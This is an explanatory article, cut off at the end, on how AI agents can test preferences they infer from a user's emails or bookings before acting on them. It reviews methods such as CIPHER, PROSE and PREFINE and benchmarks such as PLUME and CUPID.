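# Validating inferred user preferences before an AI agent acts on them

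## What an inferred preference is and why it is checked first

An inferred preference is a guess about what a person wants, based on what the person has done. AI agents are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks such as writing an email or booking a flight. They make these guesses because users seldom spell out everything a task requires. A good guess saves the user some explaining, but an agent that guesses wrong does something nobody asked for.

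An assistant with access to a user's sent mail reads three emails that the user wrote to a landlord, a cousin and a colleague. Each email is a *user example*, a record of something the user did without the agent's help (a route or a hotel booking would also count). From the three emails, the language model writes a *preference description*, a text that states what the user seems to prefer: "Keep emails under five sentences, open with a remark about the weather and sign off with a first name." The next time the user asks for an email, the assistant adds this description to its instructions and follows it, with no change to the model itself. The description is plain text, so the user could read it and delete parts of it.

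This description is a *compound preference* because it joins several demands that can be tested separately. Each demand is a *component*, and the components may differ a lot in quality. Suppose only the email to the landlord mentions the weather, because a storm had just taken some tiles off the roof. "Open with a remark about the weather" is then an *overfitted preference*, which describes the particulars of one example and fails on others. Suppose also that all three emails are short because the user typed them on a phone on the train, and that the same user likes to write at length at a desk. "Keep emails under five sentences" is then a *spurious preference*, one that the user does not hold although the evidence seems to show it.

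The assistant can check some of this before it sends anything. It can write its own version of the landlord email using the current description, then compare this *candidate output* with what the user wrote. Repeating the comparison, and revising the description each time to explain the difference, is called *iterative refinement*. The assistant can also test the weather rule on a *held-out example*, a fourth email that it didn't use to form the rule. An *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade a text or a claim on a fixed scale, usually does the grading.

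A fourth email would probably expose the weather rule. It might not expose the mistake about the phone, because if every email in the mailbox came from the train, every held-out example would fit that mistake. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes a similar case for Google's Gemini assistant, which can read a user's email and photos with permission. Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to infer that the user loves golf, when the user is only there for their son.

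### Stated and inferred preferences

A stated preference reaches the agent in the user's own words, such as "I prefer window seats". It may be badly worded or out of date, but the user knows it exists. Products now use both stated and inferred preferences. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes custom instructions, which the user writes as direct guidance, from memory, which can draw on past chats and connected apps such as Gmail.

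That is often untrue of what an assistant infers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request to remember something, though this count relies on trigger words such as "remember" and "save", so it could miss requests in unusual wording. Not every entry is a preference, and 84% of all entries had a direct basis in what the user had said. But a memory can accurately reflect a conversation and still lead the assistant to a wrong conclusion about what the user will want next time.

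### How a wrong guess becomes a wrong action

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the same Gemini feature, lists the mistakes Google saw in testing or expects. In one, the model finds a receipt for heavy metal tickets in the user's email, infers that the user likes heavy metal and suggests nearby concerts, but the user had bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother.

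This is harmless as a suggestion, and the user can see what went wrong. Suppose the user then asks the same agent to book a hotel for a weekend away. The agent favours hotels close to a rock venue and picks one on a loud street. The user sees only a hotel confirmation, which doesn't mention music. The user concludes that the agent is bad at choosing hotels and perhaps asks for a quieter one, but the agent keeps its belief about heavy metal, which can affect the next request.

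The user could sometimes trace the booking back to the receipt. Gemini will try to explain which information it used, according to Woodward, and the user can ask for more. ChatGPT can list sources under a response, but OpenAI warns that these "may not show every factor that shaped a response". The error may persist even after the user finds it. Venkatachary lists missed corrections among the known problems, such as when a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

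The best time to catch a wrong inference is before the agent acts on it, when the agent still has the description of the preference, the evidence behind it and, often, other evidence it has not yet used.

### From one-step inference to testing

Much of the work on testing these guesses builds on CIPHER, a method that *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced for a writing assistant whose user corrects its drafts. For each new document, CIPHER looks up the most similar earlier documents (one or five), merges the preferences it inferred from them and uses the result to write a draft. The user then edits the draft. If the edits are very small, CIPHER stores the merged preferences it just used. If they are larger, it prompts the language model once for a preference that best explains them and stores that instead.

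Gao and colleagues measured success by edit distance, the number of word pieces the user has to insert, delete or replace. They ran 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating the user. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. These are large reductions for a method that adds at most three model calls per round.

But CIPHER doesn't test a new guess against other examples, and the descriptions that Gao and colleagues print show the effect. For summaries of paper abstracts, the simulated user's preferences included a tweet style, simple English and emojis. CIPHER's description in round 20 correctly listed emojis, but it also listed bullet points, which this user wanted only for Wikipedia pages. The bullet points were still there in rounds 111 and 193, probably because CIPHER builds each description from earlier ones, so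 a wrong component can be carried forward along with correct ones.

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name, meant to improve on one-step inference. The method simulates what the agent would do under the current description of the user's preferences and uses the result to refine that description. It also splits the description into components and validates each one against several user examples. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tests PROSE, a later version for writing tasks, with four language models of different sizes.

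More recent work applies the idea to tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car, but has no flights in their history. When the user asks for a flight, the agent has to infer that they favour low cost and fill in "Economy". Yoon and colleagues point out that a single choice may be incidental, and their method, PREFINE, adds a hypothesis to memory only after checking it against the user's accumulated record. Errors matter more here than in writing because a wrong argument in a booking command can cost money before anyone looks at it, whereas a user reads an email draft before it is sent.

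### Two test settings: PICK UP and PLUME

Researchers can tell whether an inferred preference is right only if they know the user's true preference, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues invented users in two settings.

PICK UP is a 5x5 grid with seven objects at random positions, each with a colour and a shape. A simulated user crosses the grid to a goal and collects objects on the way. Each user likes exactly one colour and one shape, dislikes exactly one of each, and is neutral toward the rest. A collected object earns +1 for each liked attribute and -1 for each disliked one, so an object with a liked shape and a disliked colour earns 0. The agent never sees these points. It gets a text listing the available objects and the ones the user picked up, and must infer the user's likes and dislikes from it.

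An example from PICK UP, given by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, shows how easy it is to infer the wrong preference. The user likes yellow and circles and dislikes red and squares. The available objects are a red pentagon, a red square, a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon. The user takes the yellow triangle, the blue circle and the green pentagon and scores 2 points, none of them from the green pentagon. Users in PICK UP collect a neutral object only when it lies on their shortest path, but the text doesn't describe the path. Someone who reads "the user picks up the green pentagon" could reasonably infer that the user likes green, and would be wrong. The designers left this ambiguity in on purpose because many real tasks also lose information when someone puts them into words.

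PLUME covers writing tasks, with five users for summaries, one for each kind of source text, and four users for emails. Each user has four true preferences. The user who summarises news articles, for instance, wants a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands in place of "and", and the style of a children's book. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays each user and writes the summary or email from that user's four preferences. The agent sees the finished text but not the preferences. The user and agent write separately, so the agent's draft can't influence the user's, unlike in the editing setup that Gao and colleagues used. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues deliberately chose odd preferences that run against a language model's habits, because a model would satisfy a preference for "clear" writing without having learned anything.

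### PPCM and the percentile scale

The main score in PLUME is *PPCM*, short for per preference-component match. An LLM judge (GPT-4o again) reads the agent's text alongside one of the user's true preferences and picks one of five verdicts, from "clearly contradicts" (-2) through "neither exhibits nor contradicts" (0) to "clearly exhibits" (+2). The judge does this for each of the four preferences, and PPCM is the mean:

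PPCM = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4

Suppose the agent summarises a news article for the user above. The summary clearly reads like a children's book (+2), has a somewhat step-by-step structure (+1), leaves the judge neutral on the simile (0) and spells out "and" throughout (-2). Its PPCM is 1/4, or 0.25.

Is 0.25 good? That depends on what an agent would score with no knowledge of the user, and on what it would score with perfect knowledge. Across both writing tasks and all four language models, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report a mean PPCM of -1.00 for an agent given no preferences and 1.83 for an agent given the true ones. The first figure is negative because the preferences run against default behaviour. The second falls short of 2 because a model with the right list still doesn't follow it perfectly. The *percentile scale* puts the first agent at 0% and the second at 100%:

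percentile = (PPCM - (-1.00)) / (1.83 - (-1.00)) = (PPCM + 1.00) / 2.83

PROSE has a PPCM of 1.07, which gives 2.07 / 2.83, or 73%. CIPHER has 0.14, which gives 1.14 / 2.83, or 40%. The abstract of the PROSE paper reports this gap as an improvement of 33%, which is a difference in percentage points on this scale, not a relative gain.

| What the agent works from | PPCM | Percentile scale |
|---|---|---|
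| No preferences | -1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER | 0.14 | 40% |
| One-step inference with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| The user's earlier texts, with no description | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE plus the earlier texts | 1.49 | 88% |
| The true preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

The method in the third row works like CIPHER, with one inference step and no verification, but uses the prompts written for PROSE, and it reaches 61%. So about 21 points of PROSE's 33-point lead over CIPHER come from better prompts, and only 12 from refining and verifying the preferences. CIPHER was also tested outside the setting it was designed for, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had to adapt it to learn from finished texts instead of edits.

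The fifth row shows that an agent does better by copying the style of the user's earlier texts than by following a written preference description. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that a description is still worthwhile because it needs about a tenth of the prompt text, a user can read and change it, and it can serve other tasks. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE also caught up (1.35 against 1.32). For an agent that is about to act, the most important advantage is probably that a description, unlike a collection of old emails, contains explicit claims about the user's preferences that can be tested.

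Computing PPCM requires the true preferences, which researchers have because they wrote them. An agent working for a real person doesn't have them, so it can't compute its own PPCM and has to rely on the person's other behaviour.

The agent gathers user examples and sets some aside. It drafts a preference description, simulates the task using that description, compares the candidate output with what the user did, and revises the description. Then it splits the description into components, tests each one on the held-out examples, and drops those that lack support. Finally, it decides whether the remaining preferences are well supported enough to act on or it should ask the user first.

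## Choosing the examples and keeping some aside

Most of what a user does reveals no preference. Someone who flies to Oslo in economy class on 3 March had to be in Oslo that day, and may also like to save money on flights. Only the possible preference for cheaper flights could help an agent with the next booking. So before inferring any preferences, the agent has to pick out the behaviour that could express one. It also has to keep some of that behaviour aside for testing, because it can't test a preference on the same examples it inferred the preference from.

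### Which behaviour can reveal a preference

Yoon and colleagues built a benchmark called MPT (Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling) to measure whether agents can find a preference in a user's past tool calls. It pairs 4,695 requests with 459 histories of about 15 sessions each. A preference qualifies for MPT only if it meets three conditions:

- It shows across several functions, which are the separate operations an agent can call, such as finding a restaurant or booking a flight.
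- It differs between users, so no single default suits everyone.
- It persists within one user from session to session.

The first condition matters because a habit within one function has many explanations. A user who always rents compact cars may hate parking, but compact cars together with cheap restaurants and free attractions suggest thrift. The second matters because a choice that nearly everyone makes carries little information. Suppose 95% of thrifty travellers and 85% of other travellers fly economy. An economy ticket then multiplies the odds that a traveller is thrifty by 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, which is hardly worth recording. A one-star hotel would probably shift the odds much more. The third condition rules out one-off purchases such as the heavy metal tickets for a brother.

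Yoon and colleagues also divide the arguments of a call, the values that the agent fills in, into two kinds. Some specify what the user wants done, such as the destination and date, and change with every request. Others specify how the user wants it done, such as the price range or flight class, and only these can express a lasting preference. The same distinction applies to writing. In the landlord email, the storm was part of what the user had to report, whereas the greeting and length were part of how the user wrote.

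The line is not always clear. One of MPT's five preferences is for doing things alone, and its evidence includes flights and restaurant tables for one. But six solo work trips don't show that a user likes solitude, and an agent that assumed so might book one seat for a family holiday. Yoon and colleagues dropped the opposite preference, for groups, after several of their 19 annotators noted that a party of two could be a couple. It would be safer to treat party size as a "what" for both solo and group bookings.

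Users also express preferences with varying directness. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, wrote conversations for 100 synthetic users in which the same preference appears in four forms: a direct statement, a mention during a chat about something else, a hint through metaphor or emotion, and feedback spread over several sessions. Models followed preferences less well when they were expressed less explicitly. The drop was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, because the other five models made little use of preferences in free-form answers anyway. Models did worse still when they had to extend a preference to a new situation, for instance from eco-friendly cosmetics to cleaning products.

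Sometimes a preference only becomes clear from feedback spread over several sessions. For example, a user may happily try something in March and complain about it in April. If the agent records these conversations as two separate examples, they will contradict each other. The agent should treat them as one example, and either use all of it to infer the preference or keep all of it aside for validation.

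### Examples without the agent's influence

A text that the agent helped to write is poor evidence of what the user likes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of an encyclopedia article about hot dogs. They suppose that an agent has wrongly inferred a preference for a question-and-answer format, so its draft works through four questions, starting with "What is a hot dog?" The user, played by a language model, wants a style suited to young children. When editing the draft, this user simplifies the sentences and calls the hot dog "a yummy snack", but keeps all four questions. When summarising the article from scratch, the same simulated user writes two ordinary paragraphs with no questions.

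If the agent learns from the edited summary, it finds a question-and-answer format in a text that the user apparently approved. The agent has then produced its own supporting example for the wrong preference, and each further draft can add another.

This is one constructed case, and a real person might have deleted the questions. But users only edit out what bothers them enough to change. In Gao and colleagues' editing setup, the simulated user left a satisfactory draft alone, so the agent couldn't tell features the user liked from those the user tolerated. The separate writing in PLUME avoids both problems.

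The same loop can arise with tool calls. An agent guesses "Economy", the user doesn't object, and the record gains an economy booking. MPT's histories are fixed in advance, so an agent's guesses can't get into them. But MPT's evidence for one preference, a favourite celebrity, consists of films and songs that the user accepted in recommendation dialogues. This preference accounts for 1,851 of the 4,695 requests. Accepting a suggested film is weaker evidence of taste than asking for that film unprompted.

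An agent in daily use should therefore record which parts of each item it drafted, suggested or filled in, and exclude those parts from the evidence. Corrections also need careful interpretation, because a user who halves a very long draft has shown that the draft was too long, but not that they like short emails.

### Grouping by context and time

PREDICT assumes that a real preference should show up in several of a user's examples. In a footnote, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues limit this to examples from "similar contexts and within reasonable time spans". Without that limit, the agent might reject a true preference because it compared examples from different contexts or from times too far apart.

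*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for preferences that hold only in some contexts. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, who had objected to newer ones, and to embrace computational methods when working with Dr. Park, who favours them. An agent that pooled all the researcher's papers would either find no consistent preference or find one and apply it to work with the wrong colleague.

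CUPID has 756 histories, each with eight earlier sessions and a new request. In every session, a simulated user names the context, asks for help and then gives feedback that hints at the preference until the reply satisfies it. The histories are divided equally into three groups. "Consistent" histories contain at least one earlier session with the same context and preference as the new request. "Contrastive" histories add a session from another context in which the user wants the opposite. In "changing" histories, the user previously wanted the opposite in the same context.

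The model has to state which preference applies to the new request. An LLM judge splits the true preference and the model's answer into small checklist items and compares them. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the true preference, and recall is the share of the true items that the model found, with half credit for partial matches. The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall, so about half of what it inferred didn't match the true preference.

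Kim and colleagues then gave the models only the earlier sessions that shared the relevant preference. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose by 18 to 30 points depending on the model, so much of the difficulty was evidently in choosing which sessions to learn from. An analysis of 50 of the worst answers from DeepSeek-R1 supports this, since 86% of them used preferences from the wrong context. For Llama 3.1 405B the figure was 40%, and half of its errors came from using only the new request.

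Most models did best on the changing histories, but this is weak evidence that they can track a user over time. Kim and colleagues found that the models favoured recent sessions, and in changing histories the relevant sessions tend to come last. A model with this bias would get the researcher's new preference right, but would apply Dr. Park's methods to Dr. Chen's paper because the last session was about Dr. Park.

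All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones probably score higher. On the other hand, CUPID's users name the relevant context in every opening request, and each session has only one context. Real emails rarely state theirs. The user who writes short emails on the train and long ones at a desk may never mention the train, so the agent would need to check the device or the time of day.

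Grouping leaves fewer examples for testing each preference. A set of 20 emails may shrink to four once the agent separates work from family and this year from last. If the agent can redraw the groups after seeing a test fail, it can also attribute every contradicting email to "a different context" and keep any preference it has inferred. It should set the groups before testing, or test a redrawn group on new examples.

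### Counting supporting, competing and unrelated evidence

Even within a sensible group, many observations have no bearing on the preference. Yoon and colleagues sort them into three counts. R is the number of supporting observations, which contain an argument that expresses the preference. C is the number of competing ones, which point to a different or opposite preference. U is the number of unrelated ones. They combine the counts into an interference score:

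I = (4C + 0.25U) / (R + 4C + 0.25U)

Suppose an agent suspects that a user prefers low cost. The record holds six cheap choices, two bookings at four-star hotels and eight calls that have nothing to do with price, such as weather lookups. With R = 6, C = 2 and U = 8:

I = (8 + 2) / (6 + 8 + 2) = 10 / 16 = 0.625

The score is 0 when all the evidence supports the preference and 1 when none does. Here the weights make no difference, because the unweighted share of non-supporting observations is also 10 / 16, or 0.625. If two of the weather lookups had been expensive hotels instead (C = 4, U = 6), the unweighted share would still be 0.625, but the score would rise to 17.5 / 23.5, or about 0.74.

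Yoon and colleagues chose the weights 4 and 0.25 themselves, then compared them with the results of models that read the full history. When the share of competing evidence was ten percentage points higher, the F1 score for the missing arguments was about 23 points lower. The same increase in supporting evidence went with a gain of 5.9 points, and the same increase in unrelated evidence went with a loss of 1.4. Dividing the competing and unrelated figures by the supporting figure gives about 3.9 and 0.25, close to the chosen weights. Yoon and colleagues present this as agreement after the fact and don't claim to have derived the weights from it.

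They designed the score to rank test cases by difficulty, and it would mislead an agent that read it as the chance of being wrong. Eight weather lookups make thrift harder for a model to spot without making the user less thrifty. The score also doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. R = 3, C = 1 and U = 4 gives 0.625 too, from half as many observations. An agent is better off keeping the three counts and looking mainly at R and C.

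MPT also guarantees that supporting calls outnumber competing ones, although 46.9% of its histories contain both. Real users' histories may have no such majority. A user who booked three cheap hotels and three expensive ones may have no preference about price, or an employer may have paid for the expensive ones.

### Ways to divide a few examples

After this filtering, an agent may have very few examples left. PLUME gives it five per user. Before the language model reads any of these examples, the agent has to decide which ones may shape the preference description and which ones may only test it.

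The simplest method is a fixed test set. With five emails, the agent forms the description from three and tests it on the other two. This takes little work and makes it easy to keep the test emails separate, but the description misses any habit that shows only in those two emails. Two emails are also too few to catch errors reliably. If a wrong component of the description fits half of the user's emails by chance, it fits both test emails a quarter of the time. And once the agent revises the description in response to a failure, it can't use the same two emails to test the new version, because they helped to form it.

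Leaving out one example at a time uses the evidence more fully. The agent forms a description from four emails, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each email has been the test once. The weather rule would do badly because it could arise only in the four rounds where the agent forms its description using the landlord email, and in each of those the test email doesn't mention the weather. However, the agent has to run inference five times, and it ends up with five differently worded descriptions whose components it has to match up. If it then writes a final description from all five emails, no held-out example remains to test it.

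The agent can also test on the next example to arrive. It predicts what the user will do, compares the prediction with what the user does, and then learns from the result. This lets the agent use every example for both testing and learning, without using later examples to predict earlier ones. In the experiments with PREDICT and PROSE, the agent attempts each task with the preferences it has so far, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues score that attempt before the agent learns from the user's version.

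This last method best suits an assistant in daily use, since new emails keep coming. But early tests of a description use only one or two examples, and a later failure may mean that the user has changed. The method also needs tasks that the user still does alone. An agent that drafts every email will soon have no new examples free of its own influence, so it might occasionally have to let the user write first.

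### The leak in PREDICT and PROSE

PREDICT and PROSE score their agents on fresh tasks, but the verification step inside each method is less strict because it checks preferences against examples that helped produce them. When a new task arrives, each method retrieves relevant earlier examples (up to five in PREDICT and three in PROSE), along with the preferences it inferred from them. It merges those preferences into a starting description and refines it against the user's newest example. Then it splits the result into components and verifies each one against the retrieved examples.

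The agent learns the weather rule from the landlord email, when there are no earlier emails to test it on. When the user writes to the cousin, the agent retrieves the landlord email and the weather rule with it. If the rule survives refinement, the agent verifies it against the landlord email alone, which confirms the rule because the rule came from it. When the user later writes to the colleague, the cousin's email can count against the rule, but the landlord email still counts in its favour and may lift the average score above the cut-off.

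Only components that the agent adds while refining against the newest example get an independent test, because the retrieved examples played no part in forming them. During refinement, the model also compares its draft with the user's text in the newest example and may delete inherited components, but the verification step doesn't score them on that example.

The leak doesn't inflate the published results, because Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues score the agent's writing against the true preferences. But it can make the filter keep components it should drop, and nobody has measured how often this happens. PREFINE, which Yoon and colleagues tested on MPT, has a similar weakness because it checks each hypothesis against a record that includes the session that the hypothesis came from. In one of their traces, PREFINE accepted that the user is content with "modest options" after a single film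 search.

An agent could prevent the leak by storing, with each component, a list of the examples used to form or revise it, and counting only the scores from other examples. It would also score the inherited components on each new example before using that example to refine them, which would take one extra judge call per component.

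## Simulating what the agent would do under the preference

A preference description can look sensible and still lead the agent to write an email the user would never send. The agent can discover this by drafting the email before acting on the preference, which is the core of iterative refinement.

### One round of refinement

Suppose the assistant has learned only from the landlord email, so its description still includes the remark about the weather. The user now writes to the cousin about a weekend visit. With PROSE, the assistant would learn from this second email as follows:

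1. It retrieves the landlord email and starts from the preferences it inferred there. For a user's very first email there is nothing to retrieve, so the description starts empty.
2. It writes its own email to the cousin while following the description. This candidate output opens with a remark about the rain.
3. The language model reads the task, the description, the candidate output and the user's email, and revises the description. The user opened with a joke about the cousin's dog, so the model should delete the weather rule. It might also add "open with a joke".
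4. The assistant writes the email again under the revised description and goes back to step 3.

In symbols, x is the task, u is the user's text, dₛ is the description after s revisions, and aₛ is the candidate output written under it:

aₛ = LLM(x, dₛ)

dₛ₊₁ = LLM(revision prompt, dₛ, u, aₛ)

The first line is the simulation, in which the agent does the task under the current description. The second is the revision, in which the model uses the current description, the user's text and the latest candidate output to write the next description. In the revision prompt, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tell the model to make as few changes as possible, not to soften existing preferences, and to leave the description alone if it finds no clear difference.

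The comparison is only informative if both texts cover the same content. PLUME ensures this by giving the agent the same article or notes that the simulated user worked from. A real person's sent mail comes without notes, so the agent would have to reconstruct them from the email. If it copied the user's phrases into the notes, the candidate output would resemble the user's email even if the preference were poorly described.

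A language model also doesn't follow its instructions perfectly. When a candidate email lacks a joke, either the description didn't include that request or the model failed to follow it, and the cause is hard to identify in the revision step. PICK UP avoids this problem because a route-planning program does the simulation. The program uses the list of likes and dislikes to work out which objects have a positive or negative score, then collects the positive ones and avoids the negative ones.

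### When to stop

PROSE stops when the candidate output exactly matches the user's text, when a revision leaves the description unchanged, or after five revisions. PREDICT stops at an exact match or after three revisions.

An exact match almost never happens in writing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt twice, asking it to summarise an encyclopedia article about hot dogs as a haiku, and got two different haikus. By edit distance, one of them was closer to an ordinary one-sentence summary (16) than to the other haiku (17). So an agent that already had the user's exact preferences would still produce a different text, and the loop would continue even though the preferences needed no correction.

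The other two stopping rules are an unchanged description and the cap. Because the model is told in the revision prompt that its text differs from the user's, it will usually find something to change. The published pseudocode for PROSE also omits the check for an unchanged description. The cap therefore probably ends most runs. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried caps from two to five and chose five for all four language models. Since five was the highest value they tried, a higher cap might have scored better.

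Other evidence favours fewer rounds. *PersonaAgent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop to predict which tag a user would give a film. Accuracy rose for about three rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. But a film tag contains much less information than an email, so there may have been less to learn.

For writing, it would make more sense to have an LLM judge compare the two texts and stop the loop once they differ only in wording, but neither PREDICT nor PROSE does this.

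### What each part contributes and costs

To find out which parts of the loop help, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested four versions of PROSE that differ in what the model sees when it revises the description:

- the user's text alone, for one revision
- the user's text and the first candidate output (a₀), for one revision
- the same two texts, for up to five revisions
- the user's text and a fresh candidate output (aₛ) at each revision, which is the full method

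Averaged across the four models, adding the first candidate output raised the score by 3.8 percentile points. Repeating the revision added another 7.8 points, and writing fresh candidates added 3.2 more, for a total of 14.8. The standard error for each version is about 2 points, so the two smaller gains could partly be due to chance.

The averages also hide large differences between the models. The PPCM scores for each model, converted to that model's own percentile scale, give these gains:

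| Model | First candidate output | Repeated revision | Fresh candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.9 | 13.0 | 1.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.0 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | -1.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.3 |

Fresh candidates made little difference for the three weaker models. They mattered most for GPT-4o, which a single comparison didn't help at all. This may be because GPT-4o follows a description more faithfully, so its new draft shows more clearly what the description still lacks. If so, fresh candidates should also help today's much stronger models, though one model is weak evidence for that.

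The earlier ablation of PREDICT, which used GPT-4o on the grid and both writing tasks, shows a similar pattern. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report 4.3 points for repeated revision, 3.9 for fresh candidates and 9.0 in total, which leaves 0.8 for the first comparison. Their text gives 2.3, but that doesn't match the total or the scores in their results table. For tool calls, Yoon and colleagues attribute PREFINE's gains to its verifier rather than to repeated refinement.

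All these gains are in the quality of the output, and the descriptions improved much less. An LLM judge rated each PROSE description from 0 to 4 for similarity to the user's true preferences. The average was 1.32 when the model saw only the user's text and 1.49 with the full method. The descriptions also became longer. For the summary task, GPT-4o's descriptions grew from an average of 228 characters to 447, although the true preferences take up only 121.

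These results are compatible because PPCM checks only whether the output shows the true preferences, so it doesn't penalize an extra demand unless that demand interferes with one of them. A longer description is more likely to include something the user wants, but it can also include several things the user doesn't care about. Unnecessary demands are a bigger problem for an agent that books hotels than for one that writes summaries, because they could rule out the best hotel.

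The full method also uses far more tokens than the single-step version with the same style of prompts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that PROSE used 5.87 times as many prompt tokens (the word pieces a model reads) and 6.07 times as many generated tokens, counting those used to split and check the preferences afterwards. The PREDICT paper reports exactly the same two ratios, although its loop has a lower cap and it used different experiments. One pair was probably carried over from the other, so the evidence only supports an estimate of about six times.

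The full method uses more tokens than the single-step version but scores 12 points higher. The user doesn't have to wait, because the agent can refine its description after finishing a task, which is why Zhang and colleagues run their loop between sessions. Whether the extra tokens are worth it depends on how often the agent will use the description and how serious a mistake would be.

### Drift towards one example

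Every round compares a new candidate output with the same user example. The first few revisions can pick up obvious habits, such as capital letters or short sentences. Once the preference description covers those, more of the remaining differences come from the example's subject matter. If the model treats these as preferences too, the description overfits to that example.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues print refinement logs for a simulated user who summarises paper abstracts and wants a question-and-answer structure, personification, archaic language and the style of a podcast. The model started from an empty description of these preferences. Its first version included a "poetic and narrative style" with archaic language. The second correctly added a podcast format, and the fourth added personified metaphors. But the fifth also included episode titles "evoking transformation and mystery"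 and an instruction to "conclude with harmony and enlightenment", neither of which was among the user's preferences.

None of this user's true preferences involve harmony or enlightenment. The phrase most likely describes how one summary happened to end. If the next abstract is about battery chemistry, the agent will still have to mention enlightenment in its summary. The user did want a question-and-answer structure, but the description never included it, although the final version listed frequent rhetorical questions.

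In another run, the descriptions went back and forth on emojis. This user wanted the style of a tweet, among other things. The first description asked for "symbols or emojis", the third said to limit them, the fourth asked for emojis for emphasis, and the fifth asked for fewer. The model seems to have been adjusting the number of emojis to fit one text. It also did not follow the instruction not to soften existing preferences, changing "use rhetorical questions" to "use rhetorical questions strategically".

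But a lower cap would have hurt a third run, in which the user wanted summaries in the style of old-timey radio. The first description listed vivid imagery and a narrative style, which could apply to almost anything. "Auditory" appeared in the second version, "reminiscent of a radio broadcast" in the fourth, and "classic radio broadcast" in the fifth. Stopping after two rounds would have kept enlightenment out of the podcast user's run, but the agent would have missed the radio style in this one.

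These are selected examples, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't count how often each pattern occurs. Still, the examples make it unlikely that any fixed cap will work well for everyone.

One remedy is to compare several examples in each round, as Zhang and colleagues do in PersonaAgent. The agent repeats a batch of the user's recent tasks under the current description, a language model writes feedback on each mismatch with what the user did, and one revision takes all the feedback into account. A weather remark that fits one email in five would then get four objections. Larger batches gave better results on film tagging. Removing the whole refinement step lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 48.7% on film tagging and from 91.9% to 89.4% on citation prediction. The differences are modest, but they come from records of people's own choices rather than preferences researchers invented.

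Another remedy is to keep every version and choose between them at the end. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) refines a set of instructions for shortening user profiles to suit a task. It revises the instructions over five rounds with feedback from 20 examples, scores every version on a separate set of examples, and keeps the one with the highest score, because revisions in words don't reliably improve a text. The instructions don't describe one person's preferences, and the two sets of examples come from different people. The reported gains also don't isolate the effect of choosing the best version.

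The same idea could work for a single user with enough examples. The agent would refine the description on some emails, test each version on others and keep the one whose outputs came closest to what the user wrote. The version with "Conclude with harmony and enlightenment" would probably do worse than the one before it. With only five emails, however, the agent would be choosing between six versions (including the starting one) by testing them on one or two emails, and the best result might be due to chance.

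PROSE also keeps all its versions, but it pools their demands and removes the bad ones in a later check. For the tweet user, the pool would include advice both to limit emojis and to add them.

### When the wrong preference produces the right route

In PICK UP, exact matches do happen, because the record lists only which objects the user collected. The loop can therefore stop too early, while the description still contains a wrong preference.

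In the earlier grid example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, the user likes yellow and circles and dislikes red and squares. The user takes a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon but leaves two red objects. Suppose the start, the yellow triangle, the blue circle, the green pentagon and the goal lie in that order along one row, with the red objects elsewhere. The user wants the triangle and the circle, and picks up the pentagon because it is on the way to the goal.

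Suppose the agent infers "likes green" instead of "likes circles". It goes to collect the triangle and the pentagon, and picks up the circle because it is between them. This candidate output has the same route and the same three objects as the user example, so the loop stops and the agent keeps the wrong description.

The agent's description also lists two liked colours and no liked shape, which is impossible for a PICK UP user, but the agent lacks that information.

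Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues score descriptions in PICK UP by overlap, the number of preferences that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. The true set and the agent's set share "likes yellow", "dislikes red" and "dislikes squares". Together they contain five different preferences, because "likes circles" is only in one and "likes green" only in the other:

overlap = 3 / 5 = 0.6

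If the agent had added "likes green" without dropping "likes circles", the sets would share four preferences out of five, for an overlap of 0.8. The resulting description would also reproduce the user's route.

More rounds on this layout can't help, because all three descriptions already fit it. The agent needs a layout where they lead to different choices. In one such layout, the start and the goal are at opposite ends of the middle row, with the yellow triangle halfway between them. The blue circle is directly above the triangle, at the top edge of the grid, and the green pentagon is directly below it, at the bottom edge. The red objects can go in the corners. Neither the circle nor the pentagon is now on the way to anything else.

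| Description | Objects collected in the first layout | Objects collected in the second layout | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
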